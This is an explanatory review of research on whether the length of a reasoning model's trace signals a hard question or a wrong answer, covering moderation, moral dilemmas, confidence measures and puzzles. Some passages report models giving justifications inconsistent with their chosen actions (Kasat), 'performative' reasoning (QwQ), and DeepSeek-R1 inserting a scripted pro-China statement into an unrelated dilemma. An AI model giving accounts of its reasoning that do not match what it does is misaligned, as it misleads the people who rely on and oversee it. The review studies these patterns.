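In Davidson's experiment, pairs of harmless posts drew some of the longest traces, so a system that flagged long traces would send many harmless posts to reviewers, who would have nothing to remove. These traces may have been long because the model had to choose between two posts. Moderators usually judge posts one at a time, and a harmless post is probably easy to clear when there is nothing to compare it with. Davidson says posts judged in isolation need further study. He also notes that real posts are more varied than his. A platform would have to adjust for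 their greater variation in length.

Platforms can also use other signals. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small statistical model to predict when a language model's moderation decision was wrong. It used the probabilities the language model gave to its possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it had marked the case as inconclusive. On 1,680 English texts, removing the answer probabilities usually hurt the predictions most. With all the signals, the system sent 148 of GPT-4o-mini's decisions to reviewers, while the best method based on answer probabilities alone sent 331. The system's estimated cost was 71% lower than that method's.

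Bachar and colleagues also tried measures taken from the model's written reasoning, but left these out of the results. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more confident, but their confidence didn't predict any better whether they were right. Bachar and colleagues didn't test trace length, and some of the models they used, such as GPT-4o, are not reasoning models. But anyone proposing to use trace length should check whether it adds anything to the answer probabilities, which don't require the model to write out long reasoning for every post.

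In their system, a model could also indicate whether it was uncertain because it lacked evidence, for instance when a video frame was unclear, or because the policy didn't cover the case. An experienced reviewer should handle the cases that lack evidence, and someone should revise the policy to cover the others. A platform can't tell from trace length alone which action is needed.

There is another reason for caution if the aim is to find posts that divide people. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how human raters would divide over hate speech, emotions in online comments and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They compared DeepSeek's reasoning models with ordinary models built from the same starting points. On items that split the raters, the reasoning models' predictions were more accurate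 in only 18% of the comparisons. Making them reason for longer did not reliably help.

A model could still write more about divisive posts without being able to predict the division, just as a person may hesitate over a question without expecting others to disagree about it. Ni and colleagues measured the models' predictions, not the length of their traces, so their result doesn't refute Davidson's proposal. Several people rated each post in their data, so a researcher could test the proposal by running a reasoning model on the same posts and checking whether its traces are longer where the raters split.

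## Moral dilemmas with reasoning switched on, off or up

Davidson measured how long models reasoned before they chose a post, but not whether the reasoning affected the choice. A researcher can test this by asking a model again with its reasoning switched off. If a model writes more on hard moral cases because it is working something out, reasoning should sometimes change its verdict on those cases but rarely on easy ones.

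### The same dilemmas with and without reasoning

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (May 2026), by the independent researcher Sai Sourabh Madur, tests five models with reasoning on and off. Gemini's "off" setting still allows a little reasoning. Madur wrote 100 moral scenarios for the models to judge, including trolley problems, harmless acts that many people find disgusting, and current controversies such as autonomous weapons. He used the same version of each model in both conditions, so differences in training can't explain a change in its verdict.

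Each model judged each scenario three times per condition, and Madur took the majority verdict. He also asked the models to name the ethical theory behind the verdict, such as utilitarianism, the view that acts should be judged by their consequences.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Named theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
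| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning changed few verdicts. It more often changed which theory the model named, but that varied even when Madur repeated an identical request, on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios depending on the model and setting.

With reasoning off, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios and disagreed on the other 21. Of the 25 verdicts the models changed, only four were on scenarios where they had all agreed. Madur doesn't make this comparison, but it follows from his figures.

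| Scenarios | Verdicts compared | Verdicts changed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 agreed | 395 | 4 | 1% |
| 21 disputed | 105 | 21 | 20% |

Reasoning made a difference mostly where the models disagreed, as we would expect if those scenarios were harder. One comparison is missing from the data, but this doesn't affect the rounded shares.

Chance could produce part of this pattern, however. If the reasons on each side are nearly balanced for a model, its verdict may differ between runs. That makes the scenario more likely to end up in the disputed group and the verdict more likely to change on any second run, with or without reasoning. Even identical requests produced different verdicts on up to 7 scenarios for a given model and setting. To find out how many of the 21 changes would have happened anyway, someone would have to run the models twice with reasoning off.

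The same problem affects Madur's finding that reasoning brought the models closer together, because scenarios selected for disagreement in one set of runs will tend to show less of it in the next. With reasoning off, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of the five models agreed on each disputed scenario. With reasoning on, the average was 6.7. Agreement rose on 10 scenarios, fell on 4 and stayed the same on 7.

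Madur treats the result as suggestive. His test gives a 2.6% probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, but he made about 20 comparisons. If they were independent, there would be about a 40% probability of at least one difference this large arising by chance. Also, three of the 21 scenarios are versions of a single case about killing an abuser.

The word "disputed" overstates the disagreement in some of these scenarios. An average of 5.4 agreeing pairs means that 15 of them had a single dissenting model and only six split three to two. In one of the 15, only Gemini would push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people, and reasoning did not change its answer.

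*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* suggests that reasoning can matter more than one would infer from Madur's small percentages. On taboo dilemmas, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI, models without reasoning gave answers closer to human intuitions. Reasoning models tended to favour choices based on consequences or rules, sometimes at the expense of autonomy and privacy. If the two groups were different models, differences in training may explain some of the gap.

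### Eighty times as many tokens

Qwen wrote 80 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude on the same scenarios, but the two models agreed on most of them, so the gap probably doesn't reflect difficulty. Claude used 33 tokens on average, well below its limit of 1,024. Models that wrote more did not always change their verdicts more often. GPT-5.5 changed six verdicts with an average of 84 tokens, while Gemini changed one with an average of 532.

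A more direct test of trace length would compare scenarios within one model, to see whether it writes more on the 21 disputed scenarios than on the 79 agreed ones. Madur's paper doesn't report this comparison, but he has released the 2,963 usable responses, including the full reasoning text from DeepSeek and Qwen, so someone else could make it.

The data should be sufficient to detect a fairly large effect. DeepSeek's trace lengths had a standard deviation of 406 tokens, so the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about

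406 × √(1/21 + 1/79) ≈ 100 tokens

A gap of 200 tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's average, would therefore be twice the standard error. The smallest effect in Davidson's experiment, a 51% increase in trace length for hard pairs, would be easy to detect.

A positive result would show that a model writes more where models disagree, which may not be where people disagree. Madur wrote the scenarios himself and didn't ask a panel of ethicists or members of the public to judge them. He notes that many of the scenarios the models disagreed on, like the footbridge case, are also contested in moral philosophy. But people may disagree on some of the 79 scenarios where the models were unanimous.

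### More effort on rules

Even if switching reasoning on changes few verdicts, turning it up might change more. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) tested this with cases about breaking rules. In one, a flat bans shoes to keep the floor clean. Someone in dirty boots violates both the rule's wording and its purpose. Someone in brand-new shoes violates only the wording, and someone with filthy bare feet violates only the purpose. The last two cases should be harder because the wording and the purpose lead to opposite verdicts.

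They gave cases like these to five models available by early July 2026, running each model 60 times at each effort setting (low, medium and high). GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no detectable change. GPT-OSS-120B found more violations at low effort than at medium or high. For Claude Sonnet 5, the influence of the wording fell by about an eighth between low and high effort.

Extra time had the opposite effect on people. In the earlier experiment that supplied the cases, people who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the wording than those who had to answer within four seconds. Nunes and colleagues suggest that the delay lets people suppress an immediate moral reaction, but the extra effort did something different for Claude.

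They interpret the mostly unchanged verdicts as evidence that the models can apply a rule without long deliberation. But a higher effort setting doesn't guarantee more reasoning. In a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 produced a reasoning trace in only 3 of 24 responses at high effort. If it also rarely reasoned in the main experiment, its results there provide little evidence about the effect of extra reasoning.

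The results also don't include trace lengths. Nunes and colleagues kept GPT-OSS's traces, so a researcher could check whether the traces were longer when a rule's wording conflicted with its purpose. This would be a useful test because the hard and easy cases involve the same rule and differ by only a few words.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can reproduce an effect of thinking time without any extra thinking. They told models that they had four seconds to answer or that they had to reflect for 15 seconds. The instruction didn't change how long the models had to process the case, but Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash still shifted in the same direction as people, giving the wording more weight when told to reflect.

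### Higher stakes

In *Resource-rational moral judgment* (2024), Wu, Ren and colleagues tested whether higher stakes make people switch from a simple moral rule to more demanding reasoning. They gave 200 people one of two dilemmas, each in a low-stakes or high-stakes version.

In the first dilemma, a doctor must treat ten patients in order of arrival, but the one at the front of the queue isn't the sickest. The high-stakes version makes every patient's condition more serious but keeps the same difference in severity between the first patient and the sickest. In the second, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to paint his ten neighbours' front doors blue without asking them. The offer is $50,000 in one version and $5 million in the other.

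People rated each action from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable):

| Action | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient first | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Accept the stranger's offer | 4.4 | 5.3 |

People were more willing to break the rule in both dilemmas when the stakes were higher. With $5 million on offer, a distinct group also said that Hank should give the neighbours half. Wu, Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that these people were working out what the neighbours would have agreed to.

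The ratings are good evidence that stakes affect verdicts, but weaker evidence that stakes affect how hard people think, because the researchers inferred the kind of reasoning from the answers and didn't report how long people took. It takes little thought to see that $5 million would leave plenty of money for repainting the doors.

If higher stakes make a reasoning model deliberate more, a long trace could mean that a question is important rather than difficult. Caution similarly made people slower to judge the same gift. A researcher could test this by giving a model both versions of the queue and comparing its trace lengths. Three language models gave mixed results in the 2024 experiment, with GPT-4 closest to people, but none was a reasoning model, so those results are now mainly of historical interest.

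### Verdicts fixed by training

Trace length can show how hard a decision was only if the model makes the decision while it reasons. But developers train models on how to answer moral questions, so a model may have learned a verdict in advance.

This could make trace length misleading in two ways. A model might answer a contested question briefly because training has fixed its answer. Asked whether it is wrong to eat meat, it could reply in one line that reasonable people differ, even though many people find the question hard. It might also produce a long trace for an easy question that sounds sensitive. If the patient whose cash the nurse takes is a refugee, for instance, the model might add several paragraphs about discrimination.

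The clearest evidence for short traces on contested questions comes from *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning. It gave R1 questions in English and Chinese about cultural values, such as how far people should defer to authority. R1's traces were generally 500 to 700 tokens long in English, but in Chinese it often wrote no trace. Differences in how the two languages divide into tokens can't explain the missing traces.

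Some of R1's replies in Chinese resembled prepared statements, although the missing traces don't prove that its answers were fixed. In one dilemma, R1 had to decide whether an invented country, Auroria, should share clean energy technology with a hostile neighbour. Answering in Chinese, it described China's commitment to international cooperation, although the question didn't mention China. Someone who measured difficulty by trace length would probably conclude that questions about values are easier in Chinese.

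Training on problems with one right answer may have a similar effect. Ni and colleagues examined 40 cases in which DeepSeek's reasoning model and its ordinary model made different predictions about how human raters would split. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the rating guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model considered how people's backgrounds might differ. A model that treats a divisive question as a matter of following instructions may deliberate little over it.

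All five of Madur's models would divert a trolley towards one worker to save five. He also points out that they may have memorised this answer, because textbooks and blogs have discussed the case so often. If so, a short trace would reflect how well known the dilemma is.

There is much less evidence for the opposite error, where models produce long traces on easy questions that sound sensitive. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It found that four reasoning models' verdicts on 1,200 cases depended on how the researchers asked for them. One of the models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, kept returning to alternatives with the phrase "but wait", which made its traces longer without making its verdicts more consistent. The paper describes this reasoning as performative.

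That may be right, but a close call would also produce long traces and inconsistent verdicts, as it does in the drift diffusion model. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to check whether QwQ wrote as much on cases where its verdict was stable. Both explanations could also apply to an example in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), in which a hospital has one ventilator and two patients with identical clinical profiles. As with the two drowning strangers, there is nothing to work out, and according to the paper, a model that reasons about the case for fifteen steps sometimes takes a less coherent position than one that stops after three.

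Other work suggests that training can teach a model to sound as if it is deliberating. Kasat (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, analysed more than 600 responses to six classic dilemmas from 13 models. Some models gave justifications that were systematically inconsistent with the actions they chose. Kasat argues that these models have learned the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that would normally lead to it. *MoReBench* (2025), which scores the content of reasoning traces on moral scenarios, found that most models met 72% to 85.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful recommendations, but an average of only 48% of those for reasoning clearly. Neither result concerns trace length, but both make it less safe to assume that a long moral argument reflects a similar amount of useful reasoning.

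On the other hand, sensitive words alone didn't produce long traces in Davidson's experiment, where models quickly chose a racist post over a harmless one. Madur's data could test this further. He made thirty of his scenarios by varying details such as a person's race, religion or nationality in ten basic cases. If a model writes more about one version than another but gives the same verdict every time, the extra length may come from the sensitive detail.

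Repeated answers with reasoning off would also help identify trained verdicts, but not conclusively. If the model always gives the same verdict without reasoning and writes very little when it can reason, the question may be easy or training may have fixed the answer. The researcher can't tell which from the model's behaviour alone, so she also needs to know whether people find the question easy.

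### Do long traces mark questions that divide people?

No published study appears to have tested whether reasoning models write more about moral questions on which people, or ethicists, disagree. Chen and colleagues compared trace length with human disagreement, but only for invented words.

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) comes nearest, although it looks at how reasoning traces differ and not at how long they are. It compared the reasoning and conclusions of several AI agents on 600 cases with the amount of disagreement among human raters, on a scale from 0 to 1:

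| Agents' reasoning | Agents' conclusions | Cases | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 118 | 0.35 |
| Similar | Same | 24 | 0.64 |
| Different | Different | 382 | 0.75 |
| Similar | Different | 76 | 0.78 |

People disagreed much more when the agents reached different conclusions, with average disagreement of 0.76 compared with 0.40 when the agents agreed. Differences in the agents' reasoning were less informative by themselves. A system that used only those differences caught most of the divisive cases but also flagged many on which people largely agreed.

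When the agents agreed on a verdict, humans disagreed more if the agents had also reasoned alike. This result rests on only 24 cases, but verdicts learned in training could explain it. Agents that repeat the same argument may have learned the same answer to a question that still divides people, whereas agents that reach a shared verdict through different reasoning may each have found good reasons for it.

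## Whether long reasoning signals a wrong answer

If a question has an answer key, we can define its difficulty for a model as the chance that the model gets it wrong. Trace length measures difficulty in this sense if wrong answers have longer traces than right ones. Wrong answers usually do have longer traces, in subjects from mathematics to trivia, but the link is much stronger for some kinds of question than for others. Researchers disagree about what causes it.

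None of this evidence comes from dilemmas like the son's, which have no answer key.

### Trace length and stated confidence

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) compared asking a model how sure it is of its answer with measuring the length of its reasoning trace. They tested six reasoning models, all based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on ten question sets, including medical exams, school science and trivia. They asked for the model's confidence in three ways: as a phrase such as "Highly Likely", as a number from 0 to 100, and through a list of its five best guesses.

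The researchers scored trace length and stated confidence by AUROC. For trace length, this is the chance that a random wrong answer has a longer trace than a random right one. For every model, the average AUROC for trace length was within 0.03 of that for stated confidence. OpenThinker2-32B's trace length averaged 0.73, ranging from 0.62 on graduate-level questions to 0.81 on trivia. Trace length can also be collected without changing the prompt.

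Trace length and a model's stated confidence overlap only partly as signals of whether its answer is right. Devic and colleagues found that at the same stated confidence, such as 90%, an answer was less likely to be right after a very long trace than after a short one. They put both signals on the same scale and added them. For the four larger models, the sum did better than either signal alone in 110 of 120 comparisons. Some of that gain may come simply from averaging two noisy measures of the same thing.

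### What reasoning training adds

Devic and colleagues found that trace length was not a useful signal in the models that the reasoning models were built from. They considered whether this was a side effect of how developers score attempts in training.

In the training method DeepSeek used, a wrong attempt might receive a score of −0.6. The usual version of the method divides this score by the attempt's length in tokens, so the penalty per token is 0.0012 for a 500-token attempt but only 0.00012 for a 5,000-token attempt. Training therefore discourages long wrong attempts less strongly, which could teach a model to write more when it is going wrong.

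To test this, they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics, once with the division by length and once without it. They then measured both signals on the ten sets of questions:

| | AUROC of length | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Trained with division by length | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Trained without it | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Length became more informative with or without the division by length, so the division can't be the whole explanation. But the gain was small, and stated confidence became less informative. This was a short training run on one small model, and the larger models had gone through much more training.

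Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that length can be a strong signal of a wrong answer even in models without reasoning training. The study tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, so each could be compared with itself. It also tested two Olmo reasoning models and two of Google's Gemma models that had no reasoning training. Counting each Qwen3 model twice, this makes eight models, and each tried 1,171 problems eight times.

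On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the AUROC of length was between 0.838 and 0.929 for all eight models. It averaged 0.872 for the models with reasoning and 0.878 for those without, and a Gemma model had the highest value. Althoubi had predicted in writing that the link would be stronger in the reasoning models, and reports that the prediction failed.

### Why the kind of question matters

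Althoubi explains the conflict between the two studies by the form of the answer. The AUROC of length was between 0.757 and 0.965 when models had to work out a mathematical answer themselves, but between 0.521 and 0.798 when they chose from a list of options. Devic and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice questions or questions with short factual answers.

Any model has to write out some working for a competition problem, and harder problems need more of it. Yue and colleagues found this pattern on HARP in models without reasoning training. But such a model can answer a trivia question in one sentence whether or not it knows the answer, so the length of its response shows little about whether it knows. Perhaps reasoning training makes length informative on these questions because the model then writes something before it answers.

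Multiple-choice questions also allow lucky guesses, which limit how well any signal can do. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *K* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If its accuracy is *a* and its chance of guessing correctly is *c*, then

*K* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

highest possible AUROC = *K*/*a* + ½ · (1 − *K*)*c*/*a*

The first term is the share of correct answers that the model knew, and a perfect signal ranks all of these above the wrong answers. The second term is half the share that it guessed, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one and the signal ranks the lucky one higher only half the time. For a model that is right on 75% of questions, the limit is 0.94 with four options and 0.83 with two. If a researcher scored a model's yes-or-no moral verdicts against the majority's, the two-option limit would apply however good her measure of difficulty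 was.

Length also predicted mistakes less well outside MATH-500, the set where Althoubi first measured it. On the other four sets of problems, its AUROC was lower for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. Two of those sets are multiple choice, so guessing explains part of the drop. But guessing limits every signal, and length's AUROC fell more than any other signal's in six of the eight models and nearly tied for the largest drop in the other two. How well length predicts mistakes in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do on moral questions, which differ from MATH-500 much more than those four sets do.

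### Hard questions and bad attempts

A wrong answer may have a long reasoning trace because the question is hard or because that attempt went badly. A difficulty score should reflect only how hard the question is.

Devic and colleagues tried to separate difficulty from correctness using 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had sorted into levels of difficulty. OpenThinker2's correct answers had longer traces at higher levels, but among questions at the same level, wrong answers still tended to have longer traces than right ones. They conclude that length captures something besides difficulty. However, they acknowledge that GPT-4o's levels are only one way to measure difficulty. Two questions at the same level may not be equally hard for OpenThinker2.

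Comparing one model's attempts at the same problem rules out differences in question difficulty as the explanation for a link between length and wrong answers. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which tried 200 competition problems from MATH-500 and 300 grade-school word problems 16 times each. Among attempts at the same problem, the AUROC of length was 0.715 on the competition problems and 0.636 on the word problems.

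Wang compared different models, each of which tried a puzzle only once, and found that failed attempts were longer. Mallappa shows that the pattern also occurs within one model, though a very small one. Mallappa's figures come from only 31 competition problems and 96 word problems, because the model's answers to the rest were either all correct or all wrong.

A long trace may come from one bad attempt rather than a hard question. This distinction matters less for a platform used only to catch mistakes, since a bad attempt at an easy question also needs a reviewer.

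### Does token confidence add anything?

Some researchers judge an answer by the probabilities the model assigned while writing it. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Token confidence is high when nearly all the probability is on one token and low when several tokens are about equally likely.

Mallappa examined DeepConf, which averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores the trace by its lowest average. A low score is supposed to mean that the model became unsure at some point. To test whether the score is informative beyond trace length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of length, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The remainder was no better than chance at picking out correct answers.

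The method scores a trace by its lowest average token confidence over any window. A longer trace has more windows, so its lowest average will probably be lower even if its confidence is otherwise similar. Confidence also drifts slowly, so a low stretch can last long enough to pull down the average over a whole window. When Mallappa extended the scored part of a competition trace from 2,048 tokens to 6,144, the lowest average fell by 0.74. With the same tokens in random order, it fell by only 0.15.

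Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, reached a different result with larger models. They tested versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral, with 24 to 31 billion parameters, on mathematics, trivia and two sets of examination questions. They sorted the answers into ten groups by length and measured how well each signal worked within a group:

| Signal | AUROC before allowing for length | AUROC after |
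|---|---|---|
| Lowest average confidence, competition problems (Mallappa) | 0.585 | 0.486 |
| Lowest average confidence, word problems (Mallappa) | 0.625 | 0.520 |
| Average confidence over the whole text (Braun and colleagues) | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Length itself (Braun and colleagues) | 0.686 | 0.524 |

Average confidence also did no better than chance in Mallappa's data once the effect of length was removed, so the choice between average and lowest confidence doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Model size may matter, as may the fact that Mallappa compared attempts at the same problem while Braun and colleagues compared answers to different problems. The competition problems were also too few to rule out a modest effect. With length removed, the true AUROC on them could be anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.61.

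Braun and colleagues also showed that a long reasoning trace does not always mean that a question is hard. They asked Gemma 4 easy questions, such as what colour snow is, and filled its reasoning trace with counting (1, 2, 3 and so on) for up to 20,000 tokens. The model's preferred answer was the same at every length.

### "Maybe" and "wait"

Devic and colleagues think length works as a signal largely because of what they call forking tokens. These are tokens, such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", that a model tends to write at points where several continuations are about equally likely. If a model reaches many such points on a question it can't settle, it will write both more forking tokens and a longer trace.

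To test this, they found the 50 tokens chosen with the most uncertainty and counted how often these appeared in each trace. For OpenThinker2, the count had an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.73 for length. Counting only the single best token for each set of questions gave 0.72, and that token was "maybe" on seven of the ten sets. The 0.72 is somewhat inflated because they chose each token after seeing how well it did on that set.

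A longer text contains more of almost every word. Althoubi counted hedging expressions in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 and found an AUROC of 0.807. After removing the part of the count that length explained, the AUROC was 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. In that case, the count was mostly an indirect measure of length and added nothing for someone who already knew the length. Uncertainty could still make traces longer, since removing length would also remove any uncertainty that shows up as length.

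SelfDoubt, a rival signal, uses the ratio of hedges ("I think it might be 49") to checks ("let me verify that"). If a model hedges ten times in the number-base puzzle, its ratio is 1 if it also checks its work ten times and 5 if it checks only twice. It seems reasonable to trust the answer with the lower ratio more, because the model went back to test what it was unsure about. The ratio should also depend less on length than a simple count does. If a trace doubles in length and contains twice as many hedges and checks, the ratio stays the same.

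A ratio that cancels out length may predict mistakes poorly if hedging predicts them mainly because it increases with length. When Althoubi divided the number of hedges by length, the AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.611. In Mallappa's data, wrong attempts contained slightly more words such as "wait" for their length, with 6.7 per thousand tokens on the competition problems, compared with 5.8 in correct attempts.

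The result also depends on which words are counted. "Wait" may introduce a doubt or a check. Braun and colleagues scored traces by how many different uncertainty words they contained, and found AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.63. When they subtracted the number of different certainty words, the AUROCs fell to between 0.33 and 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Traces with more certainty words relative to uncertainty words were therefore more often wrong. Certainty words are not the same as checks, but a method that relies on word lists could go wrong in a similar way.

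Moral questions would make the ratio harder to interpret. A model considering the son's promise might write that his father would perhaps understand, or that the guilt might fade. These are hedges, but also sensible things to say about the future. The model can check little besides the household budget, so its ratio could be high on almost any moral dilemma, whether or not it was close to choosing the other verdict.

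### Recall and calculation

A longer trace can help a model finish a long sum, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. A model asked who was mayor of a small village in 1931 might quickly give a plausible but wrong name after a short trace. We might therefore expect length to be a poor signal of wrong answers in factual recall.

In these results, whether a question requires recall or calculation doesn't predict well how reliably length signals a wrong answer. For OpenThinker2, length worked best on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.81, the highest of the ten question sets. NonambigQA, another set of short factual questions, gave 0.75, also above the model's average. Perhaps the model tends to propose one name after another when it doesn't know the answer. But in the smaller model that Devic and colleagues trained themselves, length worked fairly well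 on TriviaQA, at 0.64 to 0.68, and was close to useless on NonambigQA, at 0.48 to 0.52.

Braun and colleagues used four sets of questions, including TriviaQA. On every set, the median wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right answer. The lengths of right and wrong answers still overlapped so much that Braun and colleagues describe length as useful on average but not enough to judge a single answer.

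Trace lengths for right and wrong answers can overlap heavily even when the AUROC is fairly high. If the logarithms of the lengths follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.81 means that the two curves overlap by more than half. In about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the wrong answer has the shorter trace. A reviewer who reads only long traces is most likely to miss these wrong answers.

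Nguyen, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, found a similar pattern in response times when they gave six systems 1,766 multiple-choice exam questions about surgery of the mouth and jaw. OpenAI's o3 was right 87.3% of the time. Its median time was 2.0 seconds for right answers and 2.5 seconds for wrong ones. The middle half of the times ran from 1.5 to 3.4 seconds for right answers and from 1.8 to 4.5 for wrong ones, so a three-second answer could easily be right or wrong. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, took 0.2 seconds for both right and wrong answers.

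The half-second gap is difficult to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues sent the questions in groups of ten and recorded one time for each group. If they divided that time equally among the questions, a right and a wrong answer in the same group would have the same time, and the gap would mean that groups with more mistakes took longer. The wrong answers might have taken much more than half a second longer, or some groups might have covered harder topics.

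They suggest that deeper reasoning helps most on questions that need several steps, while a quick model does just as well when one fact is enough. Their results only partly support this. In anatomy, where many questions presumably test recall, o3 answered 97.0% correctly and GPT-4o 82.8%. However, all six systems got 73 questions wrong, and many of these depended on rare facts, such as the percentage of transplanted fat that the body eventually loses. They don't report whether the systems were slow on those questions, so we can't tell whether a model writes more when it lacks a fact.

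### Mistakes that the model repeats

A short reasoning trace can still contain a mistake, so a researcher might ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Agreement usually predicts correctness better than trace length does. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, agreement had an AUROC of 0.918 on MATH-500.

But reasoning also makes a model more likely to repeat the same mistake. Althoubi measured this as the chance that two wrong answers to a problem are identical:

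*C* = sum of *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

where *n* is the number of wrong answers, *nₐ* is the number of times the model gave a particular wrong answer, and the sum covers all the different wrong answers. Suppose a model gets the number-base puzzle wrong six times. It answers 21 four times and 49 twice, because it finds one base and forgets to add the other. Then *C* is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47. If all six wrong answers were different, *C* would be 0.

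For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, *C* was 0.38 with reasoning off and 0.51 with it on. *C* rose in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five problem sets. Because a model gets different problems wrong when it reasons, Althoubi repeated the comparisons using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. *C* rose in all nine that had enough data.

This weakens the test suggested by the drift diffusion model, in which a judge torn between two verdicts gives different answers on different occasions. If a reasoning model gives the same verdict a hundred times, the case may be clear, or the model may be making the same mistake every time.

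### Questions that have no answer

Some questions can't be answered because they leave out necessary information. For example, "A carer earns £12 an hour. How much does she earn in a week?" doesn't give the number of hours. The question is easy to deal with because the omission is obvious, but a model that tries to solve it may still write a great deal.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on answerable and unanswerable questions. The 24 questions for people were split evenly between the two. Some were school mathematics problems, with a necessary number missing from the unanswerable ones, and others tested common sense. Participants said whether each question was answerable, then typed either a solution or an explanation of what was missing. The analysis covered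 83 people.

People recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. On the mathematics problems, they may have been slightly faster when a number was missing. They took about 13% longer when a correct answer earned a larger bonus than when the instructions didn't mention one, even though the questions were no harder. The same happened with the judgements of generous and stingy gifts.

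The reasoning models were worse than people at recognising unanswerable questions, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing and told them to stop as soon as they noticed. Their traces were at least as long on these questions as on answerable ones, but Tsvilodub and colleagues found only an 85% probability that they were longer. Versions of the same models without reasoning training showed no clear difference in length and were better at declining to answer.

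The models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of the trace, so the long traces didn't mean that the gap was hard to find. Much of the rest may have been repeated attempts at a solution. For these questions, total trace length mostly measures how long the model continues after finding the gap.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small reasoning models with a new reward that gave credit for the right outcome and penalised reasoning that continued after the model had established whether anything was missing. Unlike a simple length penalty, it did not penalise the reasoning needed to reach that point. The models declined unanswerable questions 14.7% more often on average, kept most of their ability to answer the others, and wrote 44% shorter traces. Since they did better with much less text, much of the original traces was not helping them.

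Many moral questions also omit important facts. A short description of the son's situation may leave out whether his father still wants him to keep the promise, or what the care home is like. A model could write a long trace considering the possibilities when it would be more sensible to ask. The answer might make the choice easy, for example if the father would rather his son went back to work.

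## Tests on puzzles whose difficulty is set in advance

Researchers can set the difficulty of some puzzles in advance, whereas they have to estimate the difficulty of exam questions from ratings, error rates or human response times. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 need 1,023. The rules stay the same as the puzzle grows, so researchers can directly compare the length of a model's reasoning trace with the number of moves needed.

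Trace length usually rises with the number of steps as long as the model can still solve the puzzle. When the puzzles get too hard, some models write even more and others write less.

### The proposed laws of reasoning

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, set out how trace length ought to behave. They define the complexity of a question, κ, as the smallest number of basic steps in any valid solution. For an ideal reasoning model, they propose two laws:

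average trace length ≈ α · κ

accuracy = exp(−λκ)

where α and λ are constants for each model. The second law follows if every step has the same independent chance of success and one wrong step spoils the answer. If each step is right 99% of the time, λ is about 0.01, and the model gets 61% of 50-step questions right and 37% of 100-step questions.

Nobody can calculate κ for most questions, so Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested two consequences of the first law. One is that adding steps to a question should lengthen the trace. They wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and programming, each in 30 versions. In one question, the model updates a grid of four numbers by the same rule, once in the first version, twice in the second, and so on up to 30 times. For nine of ten models, the rank correlation between the number of steps and average trace length was between 0.967 and 0.995.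 The exception, at 0.875, was a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which tended to write less on the language questions as steps were added.

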